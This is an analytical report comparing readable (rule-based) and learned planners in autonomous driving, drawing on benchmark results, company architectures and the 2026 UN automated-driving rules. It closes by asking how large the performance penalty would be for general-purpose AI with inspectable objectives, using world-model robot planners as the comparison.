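The score for a scenario is a weighted average of time-to-collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), compliance with the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). Four multipliers then reduce it for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. Suppose a car makes 60% of the expected progress and is otherwise faultless. It scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.875, or 87.5 on the 100-point scale that most papers use. If it also strays into an oncoming lane far enough to incur a multiplier of 0.5, its score drops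 to about 44. If it causes a collision with another vehicle, it scores zero.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network that saw only the lane's centre line and the car's own recent motion. It had the best open-loop score in their comparison, 86, but scored 50 to 54 in closed loop, where its errors accumulated and could carry it off the road. IDM, used as a planner, scored 38 in open loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop. The closed-loop score is the better guide to the performance penalty because a real car also has to deal with the consequences of its errors.

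### How PDM-Closed won in 2023

PDM-Closed turns IDM into a planner that compares alternatives. It first searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route, and it assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It then makes 15 proposals by running IDM at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit, along the lane's centre line and one metre to either side. It simulates each proposal with the benchmark's steering controller and vehicle model, so it scores and chooses between the paths the car would actually drive.

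When Dauner and colleagues removed the choice of speeds, the score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 88. Without the forecasts, it fell to 86.

The planners' test set, Val14, contains 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. PDM-Closed scored 93 in non-reactive traffic and 92 in reactive traffic. The best learned planner scored 73 and 72, less than plain IDM. The recorded human trajectories scored 94 in non-reactive traffic, so PDM-Closed had little left to gain there.

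A hybrid version of the planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, but its learned part did not affect the driving. The network adjusted only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the steering controller does not use. These adjustments doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84. In a version where the network also adjusted the first two seconds, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

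### Learned planners close the gap

Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced Diffusion Planner in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*. It is a network that turns random noise, step by step, into a trajectory like those of human drivers. It can run alone or with a rule-based refinement stage that scores variations of its plan. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner by trial and error in simulation. The planner earns reward for completing the route and loses some for minor infractions, and a collision ends the attempt early.

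*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collects the published scores, including those on Test14-hard, a harder set of scenarios.

| Planner | Kind | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, non-reactive | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Readable | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
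| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Hybrid | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |

On Val14, PDM-Closed is still 1.5 points ahead of CaRL in both kinds of traffic. One point is equivalent to about 11 of the 1,118 scenarios going from zero to full marks, so the lead is equivalent to about 17 scenarios. Another learned planner, GIGAFLOW, has overtaken PDM-Closed. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 93.8 in reactive traffic for GIGAFLOW, which is closed-source and learned entirely by self-play in simulation.

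PDM-Closed also has two advantages on nuPlan that it would not have on a road. The first is that its formula closely resembles the benchmark's own. Look roughly checked how much this helps by testing a lattice planner with its own cost function. The planner samples many smooth paths around the mapped route and picks the collision-free path that this function ranks best. It scored 90.0 and 90.4 on Val14, at most 2.8 points below PDM-Closed and slightly ahead of Diffusion Planner. Copying the metric therefore seems to add a few points rather than twenty. The check is imperfect because Look tuned the lattice's weights against the official score on 84 training scenarios. Learned planners can also benefit from matching the metric. Jaeger and colleagues designed CaRL's reward to have the same optimum as the driving score of CARLA, the simulator in which they first trained it.

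PDM-Closed's other advantage is that, before choosing a trajectory, it simulates the steering controller, which follows planned trajectories imperfectly. A network trained to imitate human paths does not allow for the controller's errors. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) used a more accurate controller, and the score of its learned planner, LAD, rose from 78.4 to 82.5 on Val14 in reactive traffic. CaRL avoids the problem by outputting driving actions directly, which may explain part of its lead over Diffusion Planner.

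### Harder scenarios and more realistic traffic

On Test14-hard, Diffusion Planner scores 11 points higher than PDM-Closed in non-reactive traffic and 6 points lower in reactive traffic. The set is a poor test of readable planners in general, because its scenarios were selected for PDM-Closed's poor performance on them. PDM-Closed fixes its candidate paths at the start of a scenario and never changes lanes, so it cannot get around a blocked lane.

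Ghosh and colleagues removed these restrictions in a readable planner called RAD. It recomputes its paths at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, and includes the distance to the destination in its cost function. It also draws on a library of manoeuvres extracted from human driving, but still chooses using a written formula. RAD scored 80.5 on Test14-hard in reactive traffic, against 70.8 for LAD, the best learned planner in the comparison. On Val14 it scored 92.3, no worse than PDM-Closed. On interPlan, which adds obstacles and extra vehicles to nuPlan scenes, RAD scored 72, PDM-Closed 42 and LAD 40. Many of the "hard" scenarios were difficult only for planners that could not change lanes.

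Part of RAD's improvement comes from a rule that lowers the penalties for leaving the drivable area or using the oncoming lane when the way ahead is blocked. Elluswamy's puddle example involves the same kind of trade-off. RAD shows that engineers can write such exceptions by hand, though they have to think of each one first.

Realistic traffic is a more serious challenge to the readable planners. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned early on that nuPlan might favour IDM-based planners because the surrounding cars also follow IDM. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced those cars with learned ones that nudge around obstacles, change lanes and yield at junctions. The new traffic hit the tested car in 1.45% of cases, close to the 1.53% in replayed recordings, whereas IDM traffic did so in 2.33%.

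| Reactive traffic | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner | Recorded human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test14-random, IDM traffic | 91.6 | 83.2 | 75.9 |
| Test14-random, learned traffic | 90.6 | 88.5 | 94.3 |
| Test14-hard, IDM traffic | 75.2 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Test14-hard, learned traffic | 67.3 | 75.7 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed lost only a point on the random scenarios and stayed ahead. On the hard ones, it went from 6 points ahead to 8 points behind. The last column suggests that the old traffic was the problem, because human driving scored lower than PDM-Closed in the old traffic but scores higher in the new. Most of the learned planners improved, but an older one that uses an overhead image of the scene got slightly worse.

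The learned traffic may have its own bias, because it comes from a diffusion model of the same general kind as Diffusion Planner and so may be unusually easy for that planner to predict. Peng and colleagues also tested PDM-Closed rather than RAD, which came out later, so their hard scenarios still include those that PDM-Closed fails because it cannot change lanes.

### Hybrids that keep a written objective

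Le Large and colleagues built a planner called Mosaic, in which PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner called FlowDrive* each propose a trajectory. An explicit checker rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within two seconds. A written formula then scores the remaining proposals, with weights of 7 for time-to-collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort, and the car follows the one with the better score. If the checker rejects both, the car brakes hard.

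Mosaic scored 95.6 in non-reactive and 94.2 in reactive traffic on Val14, ahead of GIGAFLOW. Each of its two planners caused 25 collisions when run alone in its original form. Mosaic caused 16, which rose to 40 when the checker was switched off. Ten of the 16 were artefacts that no planner could have avoided, for example because the scenario began just before a crash. Halving or doubling the weights on time-to-collision and progress changed the score by at most a third of a point, so this objective did not need careful tuning.

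A formula that engineers can edit decided between the two proposals in 47% of time steps. In the other 53%, the proposals scored equally and Mosaic used FlowDrive*'s by default, so the car mostly followed the partly learned planner. Adding the second planner increases computation modestly, from 1.4 seconds per scenario for PDM-Closed alone to 2.0 seconds. A readable planner can still outperform a hybrid that contains a weaker readable planner, as on interPlan, where RAD scored 72 and Mosaic scored 54.

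Written scoring may also help a network that works from cameras and laser sensors. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) generated small variations of a learned planner's plans and selected the safest using explicit measures and a map. It also added safety penalties in training. Plans with a NAVSIM score of zero fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146, and the average score rose from 88.1 to 90.3. The results do not separate the effect of the written scoring from that of the extra training.

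### Sixteen textbook planners on learned perception

nuPlan gives planners perfect perception, so no information is lost between perception and planning. Look tested a readable planner without perfect perception, using UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023. UniAD chains together networks that track objects, map the road and forecast movements, then feeds their output to a learned planner. Look replaced only the planner's final output and kept all the other networks fixed.

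The replacements were sixteen textbook planners, made by combining each of four methods for finding a path with each of four methods for timing the car's movement along it. They took UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines as input, without a detailed map. Each planner returned six waypoints to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

The main test took place in a simulator described in *HUGSIM* (2024), which reconstructs real streets from recorded drives and renders what the car's cameras would see as it moves. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) counts 436 scenarios in the test set: 80 easy, 157 medium, 96 hard and 103 extreme. Most contain extra cars that stand still, drive towards the tested car or cross its path. At each moment the score is

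no collision × drivable area × (5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 7.

The final score is the average over the run multiplied by the share of the route completed. *MORE* (2026) notes that the second factor keeps a stationary car from scoring well.

UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat it and seven did worse. The best textbook planner scored 41.8. It finds a drivable path with a search method called hybrid A*, then optimises the car's controls over the next three seconds against a written cost function. The table breaks down this planner's result by the type of car inserted, with one standard error after each gain.

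| Inserted car | Gain | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| None | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steering at the tested car | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

The textbook planner treats most standing cars as obstacles and finds a path around them. It hit the standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. The textbook planner also checks each planned position against the forecast position of every moving car, which helps with oncoming traffic. This check fails when a car steers at the tested vehicle, because UniAD's forecasts do not anticipate the turn. As with the missed cyclist, the failure comes from a wrong input and not from the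 objective.

*Look* also examines how many of UniAD's crashes were the planner's fault. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so better planning would have prevented the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment cannot show whether perception or planning was to blame.

Caution does not explain the gain. The textbook planner starts more slowly than UniAD's, but its advantage was only 4.0 points where it was much slower over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points where the two had similar speeds.

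The headline comparison somewhat overstates how well readable planners perform, because it uses the best of sixteen, chosen after the test. The sixteen average 33.5, only 1.5 points above UniAD's planner. The winner's score was not a fluke, since a planner with the same optimiser but a different path search scored 41.0, and Look had tuned none of them on HUGSIM. But HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. nuPlan does, and planners that search for their own paths tend to cut corners through that lane there. The HUGSIM winner scored only 81.6 on nuPlan's Val14 in non-reactive traffic.

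UniAD is also an old model to compare against. The learned model in *WA-JEPA* (2026) scored 44.9 on the same scenarios when Look averaged the four difficulty levels equally, three points above the best textbook planner. The textbook planner was ahead on the hard level, by 34.8 to 30.6, and behind on the other three. Another recent model did worse than the planner: *Latent-WAM++* reports 30.1, and the textbook planner would score about 41 with the same weighting of scenarios. Some learned models have scored as high as 54.7 on other versions of HUGSIM, but UniAD's score varies from 25.7 to 34.5 between versions, so those results are not directly comparable.

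The textbook planner that WA-JEPA beat still relied on perception from 2023. Newer perception might help that planner too, but only if its output is in a form the planner can use, such as the objects and road outlines that UniAD produces. WA-JEPA predicts the scene and the car's actions together in a learned internal representation, so engineers would probably have to train extra networks to extract a list of objects from it.

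### From simulation to real roads

The simulations omit much of what makes driving difficult. Karnchanachari and colleagues excluded night-time and heavy rain from nuPlan, and HUGSIM inserts only cars, not pedestrians. If a planner drives faster than the human did in a nuPlan recording, objects can appear suddenly in front of it.

These gaps could hurt either design. Jaeger and colleagues argue that readable planners need special rules for complex situations and that engineers cannot write enough rules to cover all the rare ones. In CARLA, a readable planner called PDM-Lite beat CaRL by 73 to 64, but it had special rules for some types of situation. It also received data from the simulator on which type was coming, which would not be available on a real street. Learned planners also have trouble with unfamiliar conditions. When Karnchanachari and colleagues trained one only on Las Vegas,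 it scored 57 there in reactive traffic and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Simulated scores cannot show which weakness does more harm on the road, so answering that question requires crash records from real driving.

### The size and sign of the penalty

The penalty is the learned planner's lead over the readable planner, divided by the learned planner's score. A negative penalty means the readable planner did better. Each row compares the best planner of each kind that the studies above scored on that test.

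| Test | Readable | Learned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, non-reactive | PDM-Closed, 92.8 | CaRL, 91.3 | −2% |
| Val14, reactive | RAD, 92.3 | GIGAFLOW, 93.8 | 2% |
| Test14-hard, non-reactive | Look's lattice, 75.3 | Diffusion Planner, 76.0 | 1% |
| Test14-hard, reactive | RAD, 80.5 | LAD, 70.8 | −14% |
| nuPlan-R, random | PDM-Closed, 90.6 | Diffusion Planner, 88.5 | −2% |
| nuPlan-R, hard | PDM-Closed, 67.3 | Diffusion Planner, 75.7 | 11% |
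| HUGSIM | Hybrid A* with optimiser, 41.8 | WA-JEPA, 44.9 | 7% |

For routine driving with accurate perception, the penalty is between about −2% and 2%, depending on the test. The −14% figure probably favours readable planners too much, because CaRL and GIGAFLOW have no published score on Test14-hard. The 11% figure probably overstates the penalty, because it comes from a planner that cannot change lanes. A well-built readable planner probably gives up little or nothing in ordinary traffic, and perhaps as much as a tenth of its score where other drivers react in complicated ways or perception is poor. All these figures are approximate, because the definition of the penalty requires equal cost and the benchmarks do not hold cost equal.

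In the invented robotaxi example, the break-even penalty was 8.5% at 100 million miles and 1.75% at a billion. If losing one point of score were equivalent to losing 1% of the fare, a 2% penalty would be affordable in the first case and slightly too large in the second. But the two losses may not be equivalent. All sixteen textbook planners collided less often per step driven than UniAD's planner, but fourteen of them drove more slowly and completed less of the route. A company that used one of those fourteen would frustrate its riders before crash claims became a problem.

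## What have driving companies and vehicle regulators chosen?

The leading driving companies have moved away from readable planners, even though those planners score well on benchmarks. At Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, a trained network now proposes the car's path, and the companies differ mainly in how much readable structure they keep around it. Regulators have written rules that require evidence of safety without favoring either design.

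### Waymo's few large models

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and at first relied on many specialised modules, such as one that detected pedestrians, one that tracked cars, and one that recognised when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a post from August 2026, calls this "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. The company replaced it with a few large models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", would determine what is relevant. Waymo's complaint covers two of the sources of the performance penalty, engineering effort and information lost between modules.

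Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three trained parts. A sensor fusion encoder turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects, with a string of learned numbers for each. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane past it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Training adjusts all three parts together, so the system counts as end-to-end.

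Waymo keeps two readable components around that chain. One is a set of explicit records of objects, their attributes and the road layout, kept alongside the learned numbers. Engineers can compare these records with a known scene to see whether the encoder missed anything, and the simulator can build new scenes from them. The other is an onboard validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

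The validation layer is only partly an explicit checker. Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). People can presumably read the limits it enforces, but cannot always see how it decides that a trajectory breaks one. Waymo also has not published a cost function for the car in which an engineer could raise the weight on collision risk. Rewards and penalties shape the driving network only during training in simulation.

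### Tesla, Wayve and GM

Tesla replaced its explicit code with an end-to-end network around 2023. Wayve, founded in 2017, set out from the start to train a single network for the whole driving task, and argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple designs trained at larger scale tend to beat designs with more human knowledge built in.

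Wayve's and Tesla's systems may be more modular than they sound. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but it could find no details of how that sub-system works. It also suggests that the two companies may play down their modular parts because investors like the simpler story.

General Motors describes a compromise close to Waymo's, which Agarwal calls Compound AI. Trained decoders produce object tracks and a map that people can read. The trajectory generator receives these along with learned numbers, so people can read only some of its input. Guardrails then test the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Training uses written terms that reward progress and penalise collisions, but the finished car doesn't contain them as an objective that someone could edit. GM intends to derive all its products, from basic driver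 assistance to driverless cars, from one such system, which would spread the cost of the readable parts over many more vehicles.

### Autoware's generator and selector

Autoware, an open-source driving project, has designed a hybrid in which a readable rule determines the final choice. Its *Detailed architectural interface* divides driving between generators, which produce candidate trajectories, and a selector, which picks one. The selector uses only the trajectories, so a generator can be anything from a traditional rule-based planner to a company's secret network.

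In this invented example of Autoware's four steps, a car approaches a junction as the light turns red. Autoware's learned planner proposes plan A, which drives through, and plan B, which stops at the line. A simple rule-based backup planner proposes plan C, which also stops but brakes more gently.

| Step | What the selector does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenate | Merges the latest proposals from all generators | A, B and C are on one list |
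| Safety gate | Removes proposals that break vehicle limits, cross forbidden map boundaries, or fail the traffic-light or crosswalk checks | A drops out |
| Rank | Scores the rest by safety risk, by which planner proposed them, and by optional quality measures | B wins if the developer favours the learned planner |
| Adapt | Converts the winner into the format the car's controller follows | The car carries out B |

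If the developer adds a quality measure for comfort and gives it enough weight, C wins instead, without any retraining. The ranking rule is therefore a readable objective, which neither Waymo nor GM describes having in its cars. But it can only choose among the proposals it receives. By default, Autoware's learned planner makes just one, so the ranker would choose between that and the backup. The network would therefore determine nearly everything about how the car normally drives. Mosaic, the hybrid that did well on nuPlan, had a similar limitation, since its two proposals tied in about half of all time steps.

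Autoware 2.0.0 also does not yet launch the selector, although the code for it exists. Users instead choose either the rule-based planner or the learned one when they start the software. Autoware keeps the rule-based option partly because some users may want predictable planning in particular situations.

| System | Driving objective | Picture of the scene | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Not editable in the finished car | Readable, alongside learned numbers | Readable, but an AI-based layer applies them |
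| Tesla | Not editable in the finished car | Unclear | Unclear |
| Wayve | Not editable in the finished car | Unclear | Possibly some, in the safety sub-system |
| GM's Compound AI | Not editable in the finished car | Readable, alongside learned numbers | Readable |
| Autoware, learned planner with selector | Readable only for the choice among proposals | Depends on the generator | Readable |
| Autoware, rule-based planner | Readable | Readable | Readable |

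### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end driving

Waymo has publicly rejected a pure end-to-end design. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that such systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He argued that even the best models hallucinate, and that people can't refresh and try again in a car as they can with a chatbot.

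Neither the interview nor Waymo's accompanying post includes test results, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the pure systems fell. Waymo was more specific about EMMA, a research model built on Gemini that maps camera images directly to trajectories. According to Understanding AI, EMMA handled complicated scenes well but was poor at spatial reasoning and expensive to run. Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called such designs easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. If he is right, the structure Waymo adds makes its cars perform better as well as making them easier to verify.

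Waymo has a commercial reason to say this. Axios notes that the safety standards it wants regulators to adopt reward its biggest advantage, a long head start in testing and driving data. The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that have gone further towards end-to-end driving, but includes no reply from them. Tesla and Wayve had argued earlier that human values are too hard to write down and that a single network is simpler and adapts better.

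Both sides of the dispute let a network decide how to drive, but they disagree about whether it needs readable scene records and an independent check. Waymo has a lot to gain from being able to prove its cars safe, and it has adopted both. It has not adopted a readable objective, which is evidence that its engineers think one would reduce performance too much or take too much effort.

### What the crash records can tell

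Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported crash figures for both robotaxi fleets in February.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 800,000 paid miles | 127 million miles of fully autonomous driving |
| What counts | Reported crashes, including contacts at 1 mph | Crashes with serious injuries |
| Result | 14 crashes, or one per 57,000 miles | 90% fewer than average human drivers |
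| Who worked it out | Electrek, a news site | Waymo |

Electrek put Tesla's crash rate at nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. Tesla's rate is based on only 14 crashes, and the 95% interval from chance alone runs from about one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Many of the crashes were also slight. Of the five from December and January, the Tesla was stationary in one and moving at 4 mph or less in three. A human driver who backed into a pole at 1 mph might never report it, so the comparison may overstate the gap between Tesla and human drivers.

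The two results can't be compared directly, because one counts nearly every crash and the other counts only serious injuries. Tesla also hasn't driven enough miles yet to support a claim like Waymo's. If human drivers had a serious-injury crash every 5 million miles (an invented figure), an equally dangerous fleet would have an 85% chance of recording none in 800,000 miles.

Matching definitions would still not isolate the effect of architecture. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, so a Tesla might hit something that its planner would have avoided if the car had detected it. Tesla began its service with safety monitors on board, who may have prevented some crashes. The Tesla figure comes from the first months of service in Austin alone, whereas Waymo has been developing its system for more than 15 years and was operating in six metropolitan areas.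 Someone would have to change only the architecture and keep the car, sensors and routes the same, as Look did in simulation. Even a perfect comparison between the two companies would not measure the penalty for a readable planner, because both use a network to propose the path.

Waymo's record also shows that a law-checking layer does not guarantee lawful driving. Grzelewski reports that federal regulators were investigating numerous cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The rule against this is easy to write down, but a checker can still fail to enforce it if nobody included it or if the car does not recognise that the bus has stopped to let children off.

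### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves in at least some conditions. The rules come in two versions with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

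Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers have three main duties under the rules. They must submit a safety case, which sets out claims about the car's safety, arguments for those claims, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. They must run a safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling risks over the product's whole life, which auditors must examine. After the cars go on sale, manufacturers must monitor their performance and report significant safety events. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information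 on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests.

The draft global regulation sets a standard for the car's behaviour. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes it as requiring the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The system's driving must also not cause collisions and must comply with traffic rules. The draft's stated approach is performance-based and technology-neutral. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026), a statement by European parts suppliers who helped to write the rules, also says that they do not tie companies to a single technical solution. A readable planner therefore gets no credit under these rules merely for being readable.

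### Where a readable design could still gain

A readable design could still have an advantage if it made the required evidence easier to produce. If a manufacturer claims that its car does not enter junctions on a red light, a readable planner lets it show the assessor a rule that excludes every such trajectory. It then has to prove only that the car recognises red lights and follows its plan. A manufacturer with a pure end-to-end system has to rely on trials of the whole car. After n independent trials without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes around 300,000 such trials.

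But a company with an end-to-end system can make the same argument by adding an explicit checker that rejects trajectories through red lights. The checker provides readable limits, and the company can keep its learned driving. For traffic rules and collisions, a safety case therefore gives Waymo and GM reason to use the kind of structure they have chosen, but little reason to make the whole objective readable.

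Crash investigation may favour readable designs somewhat more. In May 2026, SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed a clarification for cars that collide during approval testing (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *Clarification on crash causation*, 2026). The manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show that it had fixed the problem before approval. An engineer with a readable planner can check whether the car missed an object or gave a risk too little weight. With an end-to-end system, the engineer can retrain the network and show that it no longer crashes in that situation, but may not be able to explain the original crash.

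Japan raised the same problem in an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. It said that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and need fewer detailed maps, but was concerned that their decisions are opaque, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the causes of accidents are hard to find. Japan proposed that regulators first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then consider amending the rules. This is the clearest sign that the UN rules might one day treat the two designs differently, but it is only a plan for discussion.

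A Dutch proposal from the same month could weaken the case for readable designs. Regulators would examine how a company manages its data, training, testing and updates, partly so that they don't have to approve every new version of a model. If manufacturers needed fewer re-approvals, a readable design would save them less on certification, and its break-even penalty would fall.

Any advantage also depends on whether assessors can judge what they read. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisages. The Alliance represents carmakers, who have an interest in lighter review, but if it is right, a clear cost function may not persuade an assessor any more than extensive test results would.

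The rules have less force in the United States, where Waymo and Tesla run the robotaxis in these crash records. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a safety case before launch. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country that cannot incorporate the global regulation need only tell the UN forum why. NHTSA has since begun updating its guidance on automated driving and may add a chapter on safety cases, but that guidance is voluntary.

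### How Europe approved an end-to-end system

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's end-to-end system, FSD Supervised, but only as driver assistance. The approval followed more than 18 months of tests on RDW's track and on public roads. The driver must stay in control and remains legally responsible. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

The evidence was mostly about how the system behaved. Electrek (2026) lists 1.6 million kilometres driven on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers, over 4,500 track scenarios, and documents covering more than 400 requirements. Some of those requirements came from the UN rules on driver assistance, and others fell under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules. Heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that Article 39 lets a member state approve technology that common rules don't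 yet cover. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. RDW says a majority vote of member states would extend it to the whole EU, and without a majority each country could decide for itself.

RDW's safety finding depends heavily on the human driver. In a statement quoted by EVwire, RDW concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. It also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly for the time being. The driver thus does the same job as the validation layer in a Waymo, rejecting a bad action before it causes harm. A driverless end-to-end car would have no such person, so we can infer little from the Dutch decision about how easily one could pass Regulation 185.

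Tesla's case shows that a product with an unreadable objective can reach the European market. The long wait may have reduced Tesla's sales, but the 18 months of testing can't all be attributed to its architecture. RDW would have needed much of that time for any new system that takes over so many driving tasks.

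## How large is the penalty in general-purpose AI models?

No frontier model is publicly known to run on a separate objective that people can read and edit, so nobody can measure the penalty in general-purpose AI as directly as in driving. Related designs give only rough bounds. These include robots that plan towards a goal a person supplies, language models with internal parts that people can interpret, and the many language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

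### Robots that plan towards a photograph

The systems most similar to an inspectable-objective design are robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the outcome of a given action. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which moves a robot arm towards a goal that a person supplies as a photograph.

An encoder network turns the goal photograph and the current camera view into lists of numbers. The planner samples 800 possible movements, and the world model predicts the list that the camera view would produce after each one. A movement's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted list and the goal's list. If the goal's list were (4, 1, 7) and the predicted list were (4, 2, 5), the score would be 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The planner keeps the movements with the lowest scores, samples new ones around them and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes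 the resulting movement, and the process starts again from the new view.

A person can change this objective by swapping the photograph, without retraining. But the objective is much harder to read than a driving cost function, because each image becomes about 360,000 learned numbers with no assigned meanings. If the arm might knock over a glass on its way to a cup, there is no weight for the glass that an engineer could check or raise.

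V-JEPA 2-AC beat Octo, a learned policy (a network that maps camera images directly to movements). In 20 trials per object across two laboratories, the planner picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time, while Octo managed 15% and 10%. However, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, so they had done part of the planning themselves.

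The planner was also slow because it had to search for each movement, which a learned policy doesn't do. It needed 16 seconds per movement on one graphics card, or almost five minutes for a pick-and-place task of 18 movements. Its training videos ran at four frames a second, so it would have to plan 64 times faster to choose a movement for every frame.

### What the successors have shown

Without the intermediate photographs, V-JEPA 2-AC failed every pick-and-place trial in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). To place a cup, the arm may first have to move further from its final position, which worsens the planner's score, so the planner gets stuck. The researchers added a second world model that predicts further ahead and generates intermediate goals. Success rose to 70% for the cup and 60% for the box. π0.5, a newer learned policy that takes written instructions, reached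 68% and 36%. With 50 trials per object, the cup results differ by one trial and the box results by 12. The researchers can also decode the intermediate goals into pictures that show what the robot is trying to reach next.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to 8 billion parameters and again gave the robot only one photograph. Their largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials, compared with 5%, 0% and 53% for π0.5. The planner's penalty was about half on pick-and-place, but it succeeded far more often than π0.5 on the other two tasks. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly, because the systems received their goals in different forms. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because its training data rarely used the word "lift". Even on several graphics processors,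 their planner takes several seconds per plan, which is too slow for real-time control.

Much of the remaining shortfall seems to come from the search and the cost function. The planner in *BridgeV2W* (2026) did well on pick-and-place but lagged on tasks with large rotations, and the search for actions caused more of its errors than the world model did. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) tried a cost function that accounts for the predicted path. Its planner succeeded in 14 of 20 trials on a real arm, compared with 10 for the unmodified planner, and collisions fell from four to two. Chance could easily produce differences that small, but a separate cost function makes this kind of repair possible.

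Yann LeCun, who championed this approach as Meta's chief AI scientist, left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It has not yet shown that a world model can compete with frontier language models. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, examined an October 2026 paper from researchers linked to AMI in which a very small model beat a 72-billion-parameter language model. However, the test used a custom measure of how the models represent images, and the larger model was not at the frontier. French Tech Journal credits AMI with a robot planner that succeeds at pick-and-place 70% of the time. The hierarchical planning paper reports the same figure but lists Meta, two universities and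 the Mila institute, not AMI.

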